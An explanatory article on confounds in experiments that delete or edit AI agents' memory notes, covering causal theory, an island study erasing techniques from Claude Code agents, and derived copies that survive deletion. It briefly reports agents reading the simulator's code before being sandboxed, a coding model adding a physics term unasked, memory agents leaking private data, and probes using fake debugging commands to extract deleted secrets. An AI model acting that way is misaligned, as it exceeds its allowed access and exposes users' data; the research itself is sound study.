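# Confounds in experiments that delete or edit an AI agent's memories

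## What a memory-deletion experiment tests

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works through a task over many steps, using tools such as a mail client or a database. Many agents also write notes to read in later sessions. A memory-deletion experiment removes one of these notes, reruns the agent on the same task, and compares its behaviour with and without the note. Researchers use the method to decide which notes are worth keeping and to find out whether something in an agent's memory causes unsafe behaviour. The result is easy to misread because an agent can often behave the same way without a note it had been using, and its behaviour can change after an edit for reasons unrelated to the note's content.

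### How an agent's written memory works

A language model's built-in knowledge is stored in its weights, the numbers set during training. Updating the weights continually is costly and complex, so developers deploy most agents with frozen weights. *Memento-Skills* (2026) notes that all adaptation then has to come from the input. The input can hold only a limited amount of text, called the context window. Anything that should outlast a session goes into a memory store outside the model.

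The agent turns part of its experience into text and saves it; each saved piece is a memory entry. When a new task arrives, a component called the retriever selects a few entries that seem relevant, and the software places them in the model's input beside the task. The model then answers or acts, and the agent may add, rewrite or delete entries before the cycle starts again. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Agentic Memory*, a survey of such systems, write the central step as

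output ~ f_θ( φ(o, s) ⊕ ψ(M; q) )

where θ stands for the weights, φ(o, s) for the agent's current observations and state, ψ(M; q) for the entries that the retriever returns from the store M for the query q, and ⊕ for joining the two, usually by putting one text after the other. Memory acts through ψ and leaves θ alone.

In the simplest and most common kind of store, the entries are independent pieces of text. The system turns each into a vector, a list of numbers that places texts of similar meaning close together, and the retriever returns the k entries nearest to the query. Other stores hold records about particular people, summaries of past episodes, or graphs of linked facts. A few agents have no retriever. *Remembering More, Risking More* (Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues, 2026) studied one such class, modelled on the program OpenClaw, in which the agent reads and writes plain text files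 directly.

In an invented example, an AI office assistant orders supplies for a small firm. In spring it placed several orders with a supplier called Orlo and saved the entry "Orlo delivered late in March and April". In June an employee asks for printer paper. The retriever places the entry in the model's input, and the assistant orders from a different supplier. The model's weights have not changed since March, so it is natural to suspect that the entry caused the switch and to test this by deleting it.

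### Why text is easier to intervene on than a brain

These experiments are far harder to do on a brain. Salehjahromi, Zadegan and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, compared what researchers can manipulate in each system. Recordings from human patients have revealed single neurons that respond to one concept and become active again just before the patient reports a memory, but researchers have rarely manipulated those neurons. In humans and macaques, they mostly rely on drugs or electrical stimulation, which affect broad circuits and can improve or impair memory depending on place and timing. In rodents, they can be more selective, labeling the neurons that took part in learning something and later activating or silencing them.

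In a language model, researchers can change a weight, a temporary internal state or a stored text, then repeat the run under controlled conditions. Stored text is the most convenient to change. Information in the weights is spread across many of them, and if altering a component changes an answer, that component may be one step in a longer process rather than where the fact is stored. A memory entry, by contrast, has a visible beginning and end, and anyone can read it. Deleting it changes no weights, and putting the text back undoes the deletion.

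Salehjahromi and colleagues credit language models with better experimental access than brains, not with better memory. They list several things that nobody can yet do in either: delete one memory without changing related knowledge, guarantee that an edit has no side effects, or trace the complete causal path from one representation to complex behaviour. These limits still matter when the memory store is made of text. An experimenter can delete every character of the Orlo note without necessarily removing the information it held, and still does not know what else the deletion changed or by what route the note had affected the decision.

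### The experiment and its measure

Let M be the set of all entries in the store and S any subset of it. With the model, the task and the rest of the set-up held fixed, v(S) is the expected outcome when the agent has access to the entries in S. For the office assistant, a run scores 1 if the assistant avoids Orlo and 0 if it orders there, so v(S) is the probability that it avoids Orlo. A deletion experiment on entry i compares v(M) with v(M ∖ {i}), the value for the same store without that entry. The difference is the leave-one-out effect, which is one of several ways of assigning credit to single entries.

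The definition needs an expectation because a model can act differently on two runs with identical input, so one run with the note and one without it may differ by chance alone. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026), a system for finding the step at which an agent's run failed, handles this by resampling a step under the same random policy and measuring the shift in the distribution of outcomes.

Keeping everything except memory fixed also takes some care. Al-Tawaha and colleagues ran an email agent through 1,867 messages from one Enron mailbox, dating from January 2000 to August 2001. Violations, such as leaks of private information, accumulated over time both in the agent with memory and in one without it, because the mail grew more sensitive as the company neared collapse. Plotting violations against time would have confused the effect of the changing mail with the effect of memory. The team therefore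 froze the memory store at chosen points, gave each frozen copy the same requests, kept the agent from writing anything back, and ran a matched agent without memory on every request.

That matched agent supplies the no-memory baseline, v(∅). On the benchmark in *Causal Intervention-Based Memory Selection for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), an agent with an ordinary vector store scored 0.839 and an agent with no memory scored 0.429. A gap this large shows that the store as a whole matters on those tasks, but not which entry is responsible.

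Behnam and Wang (2026), in *Causal Memory Policy*, define the utility of a single entry in the same way as the leave-one-out effect, averaged over queries, and then split it in two. An entry can affect the output only if the retriever selects it, so for a given query

utility = probability of retrieval × usefulness once retrieved.

If the probability of retrieving an entry is zero, the agent receives the same input with and without it, so the measured effect is zero however useful the entry would have been. This happens often. With room for six entries in the context and stores of several hundred, the retriever never returned 54% of the entries needed to answer questions in the LongMemEval benchmark, or 67% of those needed in LoCoMo, another benchmark of long conversations. An estimate near zero can therefore mean that an entry is useless or that the experiment never tested it.

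The choice of tasks can hide an effect too. Behnam and Wang found that 77 of 109 required entries in a LoCoMo test were relevant to only one question in thirty. The estimated utility of required entries was 0.038 higher than that of other entries when they averaged over all questions, but 0.300 higher when they estimated it question by question. An experimenter who deletes the Orlo note and then tests the assistant on a month of mixed office work will see almost no effect, since few of the tasks involve choosing a supplier.

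### Three questions that one deletion can seem to answer

Even with the right tasks and enough runs, a claim that the assistant avoids Orlo "because of the note" can mean any of three things.

It can mean that behaviour depends on the entry, so that the assistant acts differently when this text is deleted and the rest of the store is unchanged. The leave-one-out effect measures this difference.

It can mean that behaviour depends on the information, so that the assistant would act differently if its store held no record of Orlo's lateness in any form. To test this, the experimenter has to delete a cut, meaning a group C of entries large enough that the fact can't be recovered from the remaining ones, and compare v(M) with v(M ∖ C). *Is this machine playing?* (2026) attempted this test. It removed all mentions of selected knowledge from an agent's notes, left the weights unchanged, and ran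 the intact and the edited agent five times on each task.

It can also mean that the assistant used the note on a particular occasion, say when it ordered paper on the second of June. This is a claim about one event, whereas v averages over many runs. Halpern and Pearl (2008), in *Causes and Explanations*, make the same distinction between prospective causality (whether one factor could bring about changes in another) and retrospective causality (whether a factor was the actual cause, given everything that happened in this case).

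The answers can differ widely. In an invented example, the assistant avoids Orlo in 90% of runs, both with the full store and after the note is deleted. When a monthly summary that also mentions the late deliveries is deleted too, avoidance falls to 35%, close to the no-memory baseline of 30%. The assistant's behaviour therefore depends heavily on the information, but not on the note as long as the rest of the store remains. The four figures don't show whether the assistant used the note, the summary or both on the second of June.

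The difference comes partly from what the experimenter chooses to vary. Halpern and Pearl argue that a causal claim holds only relative to a model, and that whoever builds the model chooses its variables. "This note is in the store" and "Orlo's lateness is recorded somewhere in the store" are different variables, and a deletion may make the first false while the second stays true.

### Overdetermination and preemption

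Philosophers encountered these problems long before AI agents existed. Lewis (1973), in *Causation*, started from the idea that a cause is "something that makes a difference" and defined an event e as causally dependent on an event c if e would not have occurred without c. He held that dependence is sufficient for causation but not necessary, since an event can be a cause even if the effect would have occurred without it. He later extended the idea to chancy events, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) recounts, so that removing the cause need only make the effect much less likely. This version is close to what a deletion experiment measures, and it has the same two hard cases. They are still the standard ones, and *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) based its synthetic evaluation on them.

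An effect is overdetermined when each of two causes is enough to produce it. In Halpern and Pearl's example, two arsonists drop lit matches in different parts of a dry forest, and either match would burn the whole forest down. The forest would still burn if one match were removed, so by the test of difference neither match caused the fire, which is hard to accept. Lewis left such symmetrical cases aside because he had no firm opinion about them. Halpern and Pearl count both matches as causes because the fire would have depended on either one if the other had stayed unlit.

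The same case arises whenever an agent's memory store holds two copies of the Orlo note and the retriever shows both. Halpern and Pearl's reasoning also suggests deleting the copy first and then comparing v(M ∖ {copy}) with v(M ∖ {copy, note}).

In preemption, one of two candidate causes produces the effect, and the other would have produced it if the first had been absent. For example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it, and Billy's, just as well aimed, flies through the place where the bottle stood. The bottle would have broken even without Suzy's throw, but most people have no doubt that Suzy broke it and Billy did not.

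In the original run, the assistant reads the note, decides against Orlo, and has no reason to open the firm's delivery records. With the note deleted, it opens the records, sees the dates, and still avoids Orlo. The experimenter records a null result, although the note alone led to the decision in the original run.

Disabling the backup and testing again does not fully solve this problem. If avoidance now depends on the note, the note can produce it. But if the experimenter had removed the note and then closed the records, avoidance would have depended on the records, which the assistant never opened in the original run. Halpern and Pearl conclude that a model of such a case must contain a variable whose value depends on which cause was the actual one. In the bottle example this is whether Billy's rock hit, and in a murder trial it may be the side on which the bullet entered. An agent's logs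 provide comparable evidence, since they list the entries the retriever returned and the files the agent opened.

Halpern's later, modified definition, set out in *Causality Without Causal Models* (2025), gives a procedure for using this evidence. The experimenter holds chosen facts at their actual values, then removes the candidate cause. Billy's rock did not hit the bottle, so if that fact is held fixed and Suzy's throw is removed, the bottle survives. For the assistant, the experimenter keeps the delivery records closed, as they were on the second of June, deletes the note, and checks whether the assistant now orders from Orlo. If it does, the note was an actual cause of its original decision. The procedure is only as reliable as the logs, and a log can show that an entry was in the model's input but not that it had any influence there.

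Al-Tawaha and colleagues narrow this gap by attributing a violation to memory only if the run with memory is unsafe, the matched run without memory is safe, and the unsafe content can be traced to a retrieved entry. Tracing rules out many coincidences, but it cannot distinguish between two entries with the same content.

In 2000, Lewis proposed another solution, which replaced deletion with alteration. On his revised theory, one event influences another if slight changes in when or how the first occurs would change whether, when or how the second occurs. The bottle would have shattered differently if Suzy had thrown a lighter rock, but not if Billy had. An experimenter can alter a note in the same way. If changing "March and April" to "April and May" also changes the assistant's stated reason for avoiding Orlo, then the assistant drew on that entry, even if a backup was available. The Stanford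 Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two objections that also apply to memory edits. The first is that Billy could also have changed the shattering by throwing early enough, so the theory needs some limit on how large an alteration may be. The second is that the theory counts as causes too many things that merely affect the manner of an event. An edit that changes the wording of the assistant's explanation has influenced the explanation, but perhaps not the choice of supplier.

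### How deleting the Orlo note could mislead

A false null is a null result that occurs even though the assistant was using the note or depends on the information in it. Another entry may repeat the complaint, or a summary written from the note may remain after the deletion ("Preferred for paper: Tarn, Velo"). Order and delivery dates elsewhere in the store may let the model work out that Orlo was late. The assistant may look up Orlo's record again, and if Orlo were a real firm with a poor reputation, the model's weights might already contain enough information to steer it away. If the experimenter overwrites the note with "Orlo delivered on time" instead of deleting it, the model may disregard the new text. The retriever may also never have selected the note on the tasks tested, which is the case Behnam and Wang measured.

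In a false positive, behaviour changes for some reason other than the loss of the information. Deleting the note frees a place in the model's input, which the retriever may fill with an entry about Orlo's June discount. The deletion may also shorten the input or remove an item from a numbered list. If a replacement note contradicts the rest of the store, the assistant may treat it as tampering and stop to ask a manager, which the experimenter might score as a changed decision about Orlo.

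An experimenter can also overestimate the note's contribution when a positive result is genuine. Suppose the store contains the rule "Drop any supplier that is late twice", and the assistant avoids Orlo only when it has both the rule and the note. Deleting either one then removes the whole effect, so an experimenter who adds the two leave-one-out effects counts the same behaviour twice.

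## One experiment in full: erasing techniques from an agent's notes

In *Is this machine playing?*, Nathan Cloos, Antonio Norelli and colleagues at MIT erased a technique from an agent's notes, and the agent lost the matching skill. They also erased a mistake from another agent's notes, and that agent did better. The effects were large and differed from task to task, which is good evidence that the notes mattered. Any further conclusion depends on what the researchers removed and what they compared it with.

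### The agents and their notes

Each agent was Claude Code, a coding assistant, running Claude Opus 4.7 and connected to a simulated island. It received a text description of every object in view and acted through six commands: move, jump, stop, pick up, place and throw. The island had twelve cubes, a rock, a ring and several flat-topped hills, the tallest a column called the Spire. The researchers left thirteen agents alone for thirty hours each, with no task. Every hour they reset the island and cleared the agent's context, so only the files in its workspace carried over.

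Two of those files served as memory. The episodic file logged events, each with a one-sentence summary and a short paragraph of detail, and the agent had instructions never to rewrite old entries. The semantic file held techniques and facts, arranged by topic, and the agent could revise it. At the start of every session, the software placed the whole semantic file and all the episodic summaries in the model's input.

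This set-up avoids two of the problems in the Orlo example. The agents had no retriever, so any passage the experimenters deleted was one the agent would otherwise have seen, and no other entry could take its place in the input. The weights were also unlikely to contain the erased knowledge, because the island was new. In early trials some agents had found and read the program that defined the island, so the researchers moved all later agents into a sandbox with no access to that code or to the internet.

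### Experienced agents against newcomers

Before erasing anything, the researchers tested whether the notes helped. They compared the thirteen experienced agents with thirteen newcomers that ran the same model but had only blank templates in their memory files. Each agent got one hour on a fresh island for each of four goals: build as many five-block towers as possible, get as many objects as possible onto the Spire, build the tallest single column, and throw a block onto the Spire as fast as possible without climbing any platform.

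Eight of the thirteen experienced agents built more than two towers, and the best built 16. Only two newcomers built more than two, and the best built six. Experienced agents put an average of 10.3 objects on the Spire, compared with 3.5 for newcomers. More than half of the newcomers never landed a throw on the Spire, compared with only three experienced agents. The groups scored about the same on the tallest column, and two experienced agents stacked only four blocks, fewer than any newcomer.

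The newcomers supply the no-memory baseline, v(∅). One of their transcripts shows how an agent acted without knowing that moving the rock can produce an extra block. The agent worked out that twelve blocks make two five-block towers, built both, and declared the goal met. It built more only because it later noticed, by accident, that moving the rock had produced another block.

Like any comparison with an empty store, this one can't show which notes helped. It also doesn't explain why some experienced agents did worse than new ones.

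### The three erasures

To find out, the researchers chose one piece of knowledge in each of three agents and erased every mention of it from both of the agent's memory files. They then ran the edited and intact copies of each agent five times on each of the four goals, for a total of 120 one-hour runs.

Agent 2 lost its notes on rock-shattering. If an agent throws the rock hard enough, the impact creates up to eight new cubes, which are needed to build a third tower. After the erasure, agent 2's count fell from six towers to two on average, and its scores on the other three goals did not change. The original twelve blocks are enough for only two towers, and eleven of the thirteen newcomers built no more than that. The edited agent could evidently still stack blocks, but it only reached the limit for an agent that cannot make more.

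The experiment erased a false belief from agent 7's notes. Its semantic file said that the place command could not stack blocks reliably and that it should throw them into position instead. This belief may have come from the agent's third hour when, according to the researchers' catalogue of the agents' activities, it tried to build a tower of twelve blocks, met repeated placement errors, and gave up. It spent much of the remaining time throwing blocks onto hills. In hour 27 it built a small stack by hand, but the statement was still in its notes at the end. With every mention erased, agent 7 built significantly taller columns. It already knew how to make extra blocks, so a shortage of blocks can't explain why its earlier columns were shorter.

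The researchers give a more dramatic figure on the project page for *Is this machine playing?*, where they say that a "superstition" about block placement lowered one agent's tower count by an order of magnitude. The page does not number the agent, though the description fits agent 7. That figure compares different agents, whose notes also differed in many other ways. The erasure is better evidence because it compares an agent with a copy of itself, but the gain the researchers report from it is in the height of the tallest column, not the number of towers.

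Agent 1 lost a technique that the researchers had not known was possible. From a standing start, its best upward throw reached a height of 19.55, just short of the Spire's top at 20. In hour 6 it threw a block while jumping, and the block reached about 32. Agent 1 guessed that the block had picked up some of its own speed, and predicted that a throw made while falling would do worse than a standing one. It did, reaching only 16.27. The simulator's code confirms the guess:

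block's launch velocity = chosen throw + fixed upward boost + 0.35 × agent's own velocity

An AI coding model had added the last term, unasked, when it wrote the island's program. Erasing the technique raised agent 1's time to land a block on the Spire from 60 seconds to 19 minutes. It also increased the number of objects the agent got onto the Spire in the separate test of that skill. The researchers attribute this to the agent going back to placing objects there by hand, which is slower but more reliable.

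### What exactly was missing afterwards

In each case the researchers deleted knowledge that appeared in many passages. In at least five different hours, Agent 2 had made new blocks by throwing the rock, and it used them for a miniature copy of a sculpture, a ring of stones and several other projects. Agent 1 returned to long-range throwing repeatedly, and in hour 21 it made a table of seven aiming directions, one for each spot on top of the Spire where it wanted a block to land.

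The experiment therefore compares v(M) with v(M ∖ C), where C is a group of passages, and the loss of four towers is the effect of deleting the whole group. Any single passage might have a leave-one-out effect of zero. If the researchers had deleted only the rule about the rock in agent 2's semantic file, the agent might have learned the technique from its log. The semantic file probably contributed most of the effect, since the model saw all of it at the start of every session but saw only the summaries from the log. Nobody has tested this by erasing one file at a time.

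The size of the group also affects how to interpret the agent 1 result. An agent that knew only the general principle (throw while rising) would still have to work out where to stand, how long to wait after jumping and which way to aim. Some of the difference between 60 seconds and 19 minutes may come from losing these details, and an edit that removed them but kept the principle would show how much.

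The erasure may also have missed some copies. The agents could save other notes and programs in their workspaces, and were instructed to read the files there at the start of each session. Agent 9, for example, had a script that fetched the rock and threw it at a chosen speed. The researchers describe erasing mentions from only the two memory files, so agent 2 may have kept part of the technique if it had a similar script.

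A leftover copy would make the edited agent behave more like the intact one. This could hide or shrink an effect, but it can't explain why agent 2 lost four towers. It could partly explain why agent 1 still landed a block after 19 minutes, although an agent can also relearn a technique during the test hour. If the experienced agents still had their scripts during the tests, some of their advantage over newcomers, which the researchers credit to the memory files, may also have come from the scripts.

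Even the appendix on the memory edits omits other details of the procedure. The researchers do not explain whether a person, a keyword search or a language model found the mentions, or how anyone checked that none remained. They also do not state what they left in place of the erased text. They could have closed the gap, left half a sentence, or rewritten the passage to read smoothly, and these are different interventions. Researchers face the same choice in experiments on a network's internal activity. *Causal Abstraction* (2023), a theoretical account of such methods, lists several common ways to knock out a component: set its values to zero, replace them with an average, add random noise, or copy in the values from a different input.

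The researchers report no sham edit either. For agent 2, they could have removed a similar amount of text about something unrelated to towers, such as the ring, and run the same tests. Testing one sham-edited copy of each of the three agents would have taken another 60 runs.

### What the differences between tasks rule out

Without a sham edit, the first concern is general damage. Any large deletion might leave the notes disjointed and the agent confused, whatever the deleted passages were about. Neuroscientists have the same concern when a patient loses an ability after an injury to one part of the brain, since the injury may have made the patient worse at everything.

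One solution is to do comparable damage at random. *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment* (2026) did this when testing how well language models predict human brain activity. It compared an intact model with one missing a chosen set of weights and another missing randomly selected weights. The random removal shows how much harm comes from losing weights, regardless of which ones. The study also examined which brain regions the damaged models predicted less well. A decline concentrated in the brain's language regions is more informative than an equal decline everywhere, because general damage is unlikely to affect predictions for those regions more than for others.

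The island experiment lacks the random version but has something like the second check, because each edited agent attempted four goals. If the erasure had confused agent 2 in general, its other three scores should have dropped too. There was no detectable drop in those scores, but five runs per copy are too few to rule out a smaller one.

That result alone leaves room for doubt, because building six towers in an hour takes a long series of steps, some of which the agent has to invent, and so may be the first goal to suffer when an agent is slightly impaired. The result from Agent 1 makes this explanation much less likely. Erasing its throwing technique slowed its throws, but the researchers report no loss of towers. If towers were the most fragile of the four goals, they should have suffered in both agents. Neuropsychologists call this crossed pattern a double dissociation and use it to argue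 that two abilities depend on different things.

The argument would be stronger if both erasures had been done in one agent, because agents 1 and 2 differ in everything else they wrote down. This was possible, since agent 2 had discovered the jumping throw in hour 5, and agent 1's island at one point had 25 blocks created by dropping the rock.

The two improvements are also hard to explain as damage, because a confused agent should not build taller columns or get more objects onto the Spire. In agent 1, the same edit made one score worse and another better, so a general change in ability would have to explain both.

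### What they leave open

Some side effects of erasing a technique would be as specific as the intended effect. Agents were instructed to keep everything about a topic in one place in the semantic file, and single entries could become very long. Agent 9's entry on climbing the Spire had ten steps and included coordinates, directions of approach and a warning about getting stuck while carrying the rock. Removing all mentions of rock-shattering from notes like these might also remove where the rock is and how to carry it. Losing that information would reduce the number of towers without affecting the other goals, and so would losing the technique. Four test scores are too coarse to rule out such a side effect.

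A note can also affect an agent by suggesting something to try. The newcomer that stopped at two towers had a rock and a throw command but no reason to throw the rock hard. Agent 2's notes contained both the fact that throwing it hard makes blocks and a reminder to do so, and the erasure removed both. To separate their effects, an experimenter could replace the erased passages with a hint that the rock is worth investigating. If the agent then recovered quickly, much of the notes' value would have been in directing its attention. Agent 7's notes likewise combined a false statement about placing blocks with advice to throw them.

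A sham edit would also have been most useful for agent 7. The agents' files grew steadily over the thirty hours and the agents rarely deleted anything, so a shorter file might have helped agent 7 whatever the researchers cut from it. Agent 2's other scores did not change, which is evidence against this, but agent 2 was not struggling with a bad file. Removing an equal amount of harmless text from agent 7's notes would show whether shortening the file was enough to help.

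The explanation for agent 1's improvement is easier to check with existing data. If the agent went back to placing objects by hand, its edited copies should have used the place command more and the throw command less. The simulator can record every command, so the researchers could count them. They say only that the result is consistent with their explanation.

Finally, the researchers chose these three agents, and they looked at agent 7 because it had done badly. An agent picked for a bad result will often do better next time by luck alone. Luck probably doesn't explain agent 7's improvement, because the intact copy also had five runs and would have benefited from the same luck, unless the bad run that drew attention to the agent was one of those five. The selection matters more for how well the findings generalize. As the researchers point out, the five runs repeat a test on one set of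 notes, so the experiment covers three histories and can't show how often a typical note matters. Almost all thirteen agents had discovered rock-shattering, so the same erasure could be repeated in most of them.

Agent 12's notes listed as "verified" that jumping lifts it by only about two centimetres, and included advice not to waste time on climbing. The agent never set foot on a raised platform, either in its thirty hours or in the tests, although other agents climbed regularly. The researchers present this as another case of a false belief doing harm. But nobody erased the advice, so it is uncertain whether the advice kept agent 12 from climbing. The agent had also never recorded the combination of jumping and moving that the others used to climb, so it might have stayed on the ground anyway.

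## Copies, summaries and rewritten versions of the deleted entry

The island agents kept their knowledge in two text files, so the researchers could at least try to erase every mention of a technique. Most memory systems spread the same information over more objects, many of them written by a language model. In *Forget the Lineage*, Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane (2026) replayed LoCoMo conversations through a typical pipeline. After each session, a model read the new messages and the three most similar entries it had written earlier, then wrote a summary and up to eight facts. From 2,795 turns (single messages) in 128 sessions, it produced 967 derived entries, meaning entries written from earlier text.

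### How one complaint becomes several entries

Suppose that on 30 April the office manager tells the assistant, "Orlo's paper came late again, same as in March." Some systems store this message word for word. After the session, a model extracts the fact "Orlo delivered late in March and April", and the experimenter later deletes this note. The model also writes a summary of April that mentions the late deliveries along with other business. At the end of May, it condenses several summaries and notes into a spring review with the line "Preferred for paper: Tarn, Velo". That line omits Orlo because of the complaint, but a keyword search for "Orlo" or "late" would not find it.

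The assistant's own replies can preserve the information too. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (Ohrimenko, 2026) showed this in commercial chat products in August 2026. A user told Gemini that they lived in Paris, then asked about a nearby river, swimming and museums. The user deleted the messages that mentioned Paris, but Gemini's later replies about the Seine and the Louvre stayed in the chat. When the user asked for help with a job application, Gemini gave Paris as the preferred city. No remaining message stated where the user lived, so Gemini must have inferred it from a chat that still included replies it wrote before the deletion, when it could see that the user lived in Paris. In Copilot, a fact that the user removed from the list of saved memories came back because the chat history still contained it.

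A request to forget a fact can become another copy of it. Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agents Forget When Asked?*, gave 135 such requests to six memory systems and found that the simplest one stored the request like any other message. In one of Ohrimenko's tests, the model kept the whole conversation in its input and was only told to forget certain facts. With one of the two models she tried, accuracy on those facts rose from 89% to 95% after the requests, possibly because the requests had repeated them. An experiment therefore has to delete an entry by editing the memory store, rather than by asking the agent to forget it.

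### Which copies the agent can read

Extracted facts and summaries enter the model's input whenever the retriever selects them, and some systems include a summary or user profile in every session. Old replies enter the input if the agent can search its chat history or if the test continues the same chat.

Some agents retrieve raw conversation turns, while others, including those built on the open-source memory layer mem0, retrieve only entries derived from them. But mem0 also passes the last ten messages to the model that writes new entries. If the agent keeps writing to memory during the test, that model can turn a recent raw message into a new entry after the experimenter has deleted the old one. Saleh and colleagues (2026), in *AfterDeleteBench*, therefore distinguish the store before deletion, after deletion and after a later write. Al-Tawaha and colleagues froze the store during the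 test, which prevents the model from adding the deleted content back.

An agent usually can't read the copies of a deleted entry that remain in storage. Ameur and colleagues gave mem0 six messages, two of which contained a total of three secrets, and it wrote 11 entries. They searched for the relevant entries and deleted three. No remaining entry contained a secret, but all three secrets were still in mem0's files, partly because its delete operation copies the old text into a history table. Deleted text can also survive in unused parts of a database, and backups can keep it too. These copies are a privacy risk because someone who steals the files can read them, but they can't explain a null result if the agent sees only what the retriever returns. An agent that can open arbitrary files might read the history table or a backup, so the experimenter should block access to both.

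### How often a copy survives

To measure copying, Ameur and colleagues planted 35 messages containing invented secrets, such as a door code and a building manager's name. The small model that wrote the memory entries copied the exact secret into at least one entry in 14 cases, and at least the topic in 22. A larger model, run on all ten LoCoMo conversations, copied 60 of 71 secrets. The researchers warn that the most capable models may copy more or less often than these two.

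Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Time Memorization in Foundation-Model Agents*, measured what an agent could still reveal after a deletion. They planted random strings such as "XQ7-VIOLET-3829" in conversations from LongMemEval and stored the conversations as raw turns, key facts or one-sentence summaries. They then compared several ways of deleting the string and asked the agent for it with direct questions, indirect questions and fake debugging commands. With the model Gemma 3 12B and 50 conversations, the agent revealed the following shares of the strings:

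| Form of storage | No deletion | Original text deleted | Summaries also cleaned or deleted |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Raw turns | 79% | 0% | 0% |
| Key facts | 21% | 21% | 0% |
| One-sentence summaries | 19% | 19% | 0% |

GPT-4o-mini gave nearly the same results for raw turns and key facts. In the middle column, deleting the original text makes no detectable difference if the system stores key facts, which is a textbook false null. When the team also rewrote, deleted or redacted the derived copy, the agent revealed nothing.

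The 21% also shows that the summarizer usually dropped the string, so whether a copy exists depends partly on which details the summarizer keeps. An ordinary fact probably survives more often than a random code. Chen and colleagues scored Gemma's answers fact by fact with the store intact. Recall of facts that can be paraphrased was about the same with raw turns and with summaries, but recall of exact strings fell from 40% with raw turns to 32% with summaries. Their test for copies counted only exact matches, so it would miss a summary that described Orlo as "unreliable".

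Retrieval breadth, the number of stored chunks shown to the model, was varied only before deletion. With raw turns, the agent revealed 47% of the strings when it saw one chunk and 90% when it saw six. With summaries of the same conversations, breadth made almost no difference. But in LoCoMo's longer histories, the share rose from 20% to 34% as the system retrieved more key facts. A copy that doesn't appear at one setting may therefore appear at another, so a deletion that seems complete with three retrieved entries needs to be tested again with ten.

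Surviving copies also affect actions. *Forgetting Without Restarting* (Yao, Wei and colleagues, 2026) found that deleting the stored record had no effect in any condition, because the information remained in an earlier answer, a summary, a plan and a cache. In a test where the agent used tools, 98% of the leaks occurred through the arguments it passed to them. *MEMOREPAIR* (Zhao, Dai and colleagues, 2026) examined six memory systems after a source was deleted. Between 70% and 90% of the affected objects remained available, and more than 92% of later actions still used the deleted information.

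### Deleting everything descended from the source

The remedy is to record where each entry came from. Whenever the system writes an entry, it stores a link from each piece of text that the model had in its input. Following these links forward from a message gives everything the message could have influenced, directly or through other entries. Ohrimenko calls all of these texts tainted. For the supplier note, the record might look like this:

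| Entry | Text | Written from |
|---|---|---|
| Complaint | "Orlo's paper came late again, same as in March" | Source |
| Price message | "Tarn now charges $4 a ream" | Source |
| Velo note | "Velo delivers the next day" | Another message |
| Orlo note | "Orlo delivered late in March and April" | Complaint |
| April summary | "Orlo late twice. Tarn charges $4 a ream." | Complaint, price message |
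| Spring review | "Preferred for paper: Tarn, Velo" | April summary, Velo note |
| Reply of 12 May | "I would avoid Orlo for anything urgent" | Orlo note, employee's question |

If the experimenter deletes the Orlo note and its descendants, only the note and the reply disappear. The April summary and the spring review remain because they descend from the complaint, not the note. The experimenter has to start at the complaint and follow every link forward. The group to delete, C, then contains the complaint, the Orlo note, the April summary, the spring review and the reply. The firm's delivery records stay because they come from the courier.

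Deleting C has a side effect, because it also removes the advice to buy from Tarn or Velo. Without a preferred supplier, the assistant might pick Orlo more often even if the late deliveries had never influenced it. Ohrimenko suggests regenerating such mixed summaries from their remaining sources. In this case, the model would first write a new April summary from the price message alone, then a new spring review from that summary and the Velo note. With R as the set of rebuilt entries, the effect of the information is

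v(M) − v((M ∖ C) ∪ R)

A rebuilt summary may also differ from the original by chance, since the model can choose different words or omit different details. The experimenter could control for this with a sham edit, rebuilding the same two entries from all their sources, including the complaint, and using the resulting store in place of M.

Rebuilding can restore much of what a broad deletion removes. Ameur and colleagues deleted a random 1% of turns and all their descendants, then asked questions whose supporting messages had all survived. The agent's score, which measures word overlap with the correct answers, fell from 27.8 to 13.8 and returned to 27.9 after rebuilding. Zhao and colleagues' system restored less, 22% of the candidates on a tool-use benchmark and 5% on a long-term memory benchmark, because some objects could not be rebuilt without the deleted text.

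A developer has to modify the memory system to record the links. *MemTrace* (Deng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) did this for four systems by inserting tracking statements into their code. The resulting "memory evolution graph" contains variables (messages, entries, prompts) and operations (a model call, a search, an update), with arrows showing what each operation used and produced. An ordinary log lists the same steps in order but doesn't show which old entry went into which new one. The team built the graphs to find the causes of wrong answers, but an experimenter could also use them to find a deleted entry's descendants.

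The graphs also show that a system rarely deletes anything itself. Deletions made up only about 1% of mem0's add, update and delete operations. Updates matter for an experiment because the new version of an entry is derived from the old one. They can also introduce errors. In mem0, some updates gave an entry a new date without changing its text.

Another option is to replay the agent's whole history without the complaint, which would produce the memory store it might have had if nobody had complained. Deng and colleagues consider such replays too computationally demanding for long histories, and later steps can go wrong for unrelated reasons. Yao and colleagues reduced the computation by using recorded links to recompute only the affected steps. Their method gave the same results as a full reset while recomputing 133 tokens (pieces of text) instead of 1,235.

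### When the record includes too much

A model's input shows only what could have influenced an entry. If the assistant wrote "Reception needs A4 paper" while the Orlo note was in its input, the record counts the A4 entry as a descendant of the complaint. Ameur and colleagues compared this broad rule with a narrower one that counted only the three most similar texts in the input as sources. Deleting one turn removed an average of 58 derived entries under the broad rule and 2.5 under the narrow rule. But the narrow rule missed some copies. After the team deleted all 35 planted messages and their recorded descendants, the topics of three secrets were still readable, as were 13 of 71 with the larger model.

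An experimenter can run both the narrow and the broad deletion. If behaviour stays the same even after the broad deletion, copies with a recorded source can't explain why. If the narrow deletion changes behaviour, less unrelated damage could account for the change. A change that appears only after the broad deletion may come from removing copies that the narrow rule missed or from losing unrelated entries.

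The number of extra deletions depends on how much text the model sees when it writes. If an entry draws on f source turns, and the experimenter deletes a random share p of all turns, the entry survives with a probability of about

(1 − p)^f

In two of the conversations, entries written from whole sessions and earlier summaries drew on an average of 126 turns each, and deleting 1% of turns removed 64% of these entries. When entries were written from four turns at a time, without earlier summaries, the same deletion removed 3.9% of them. An experimenter who builds the store can write entries from a few turns at a time, but the results then apply to an agent with that kind of memory.

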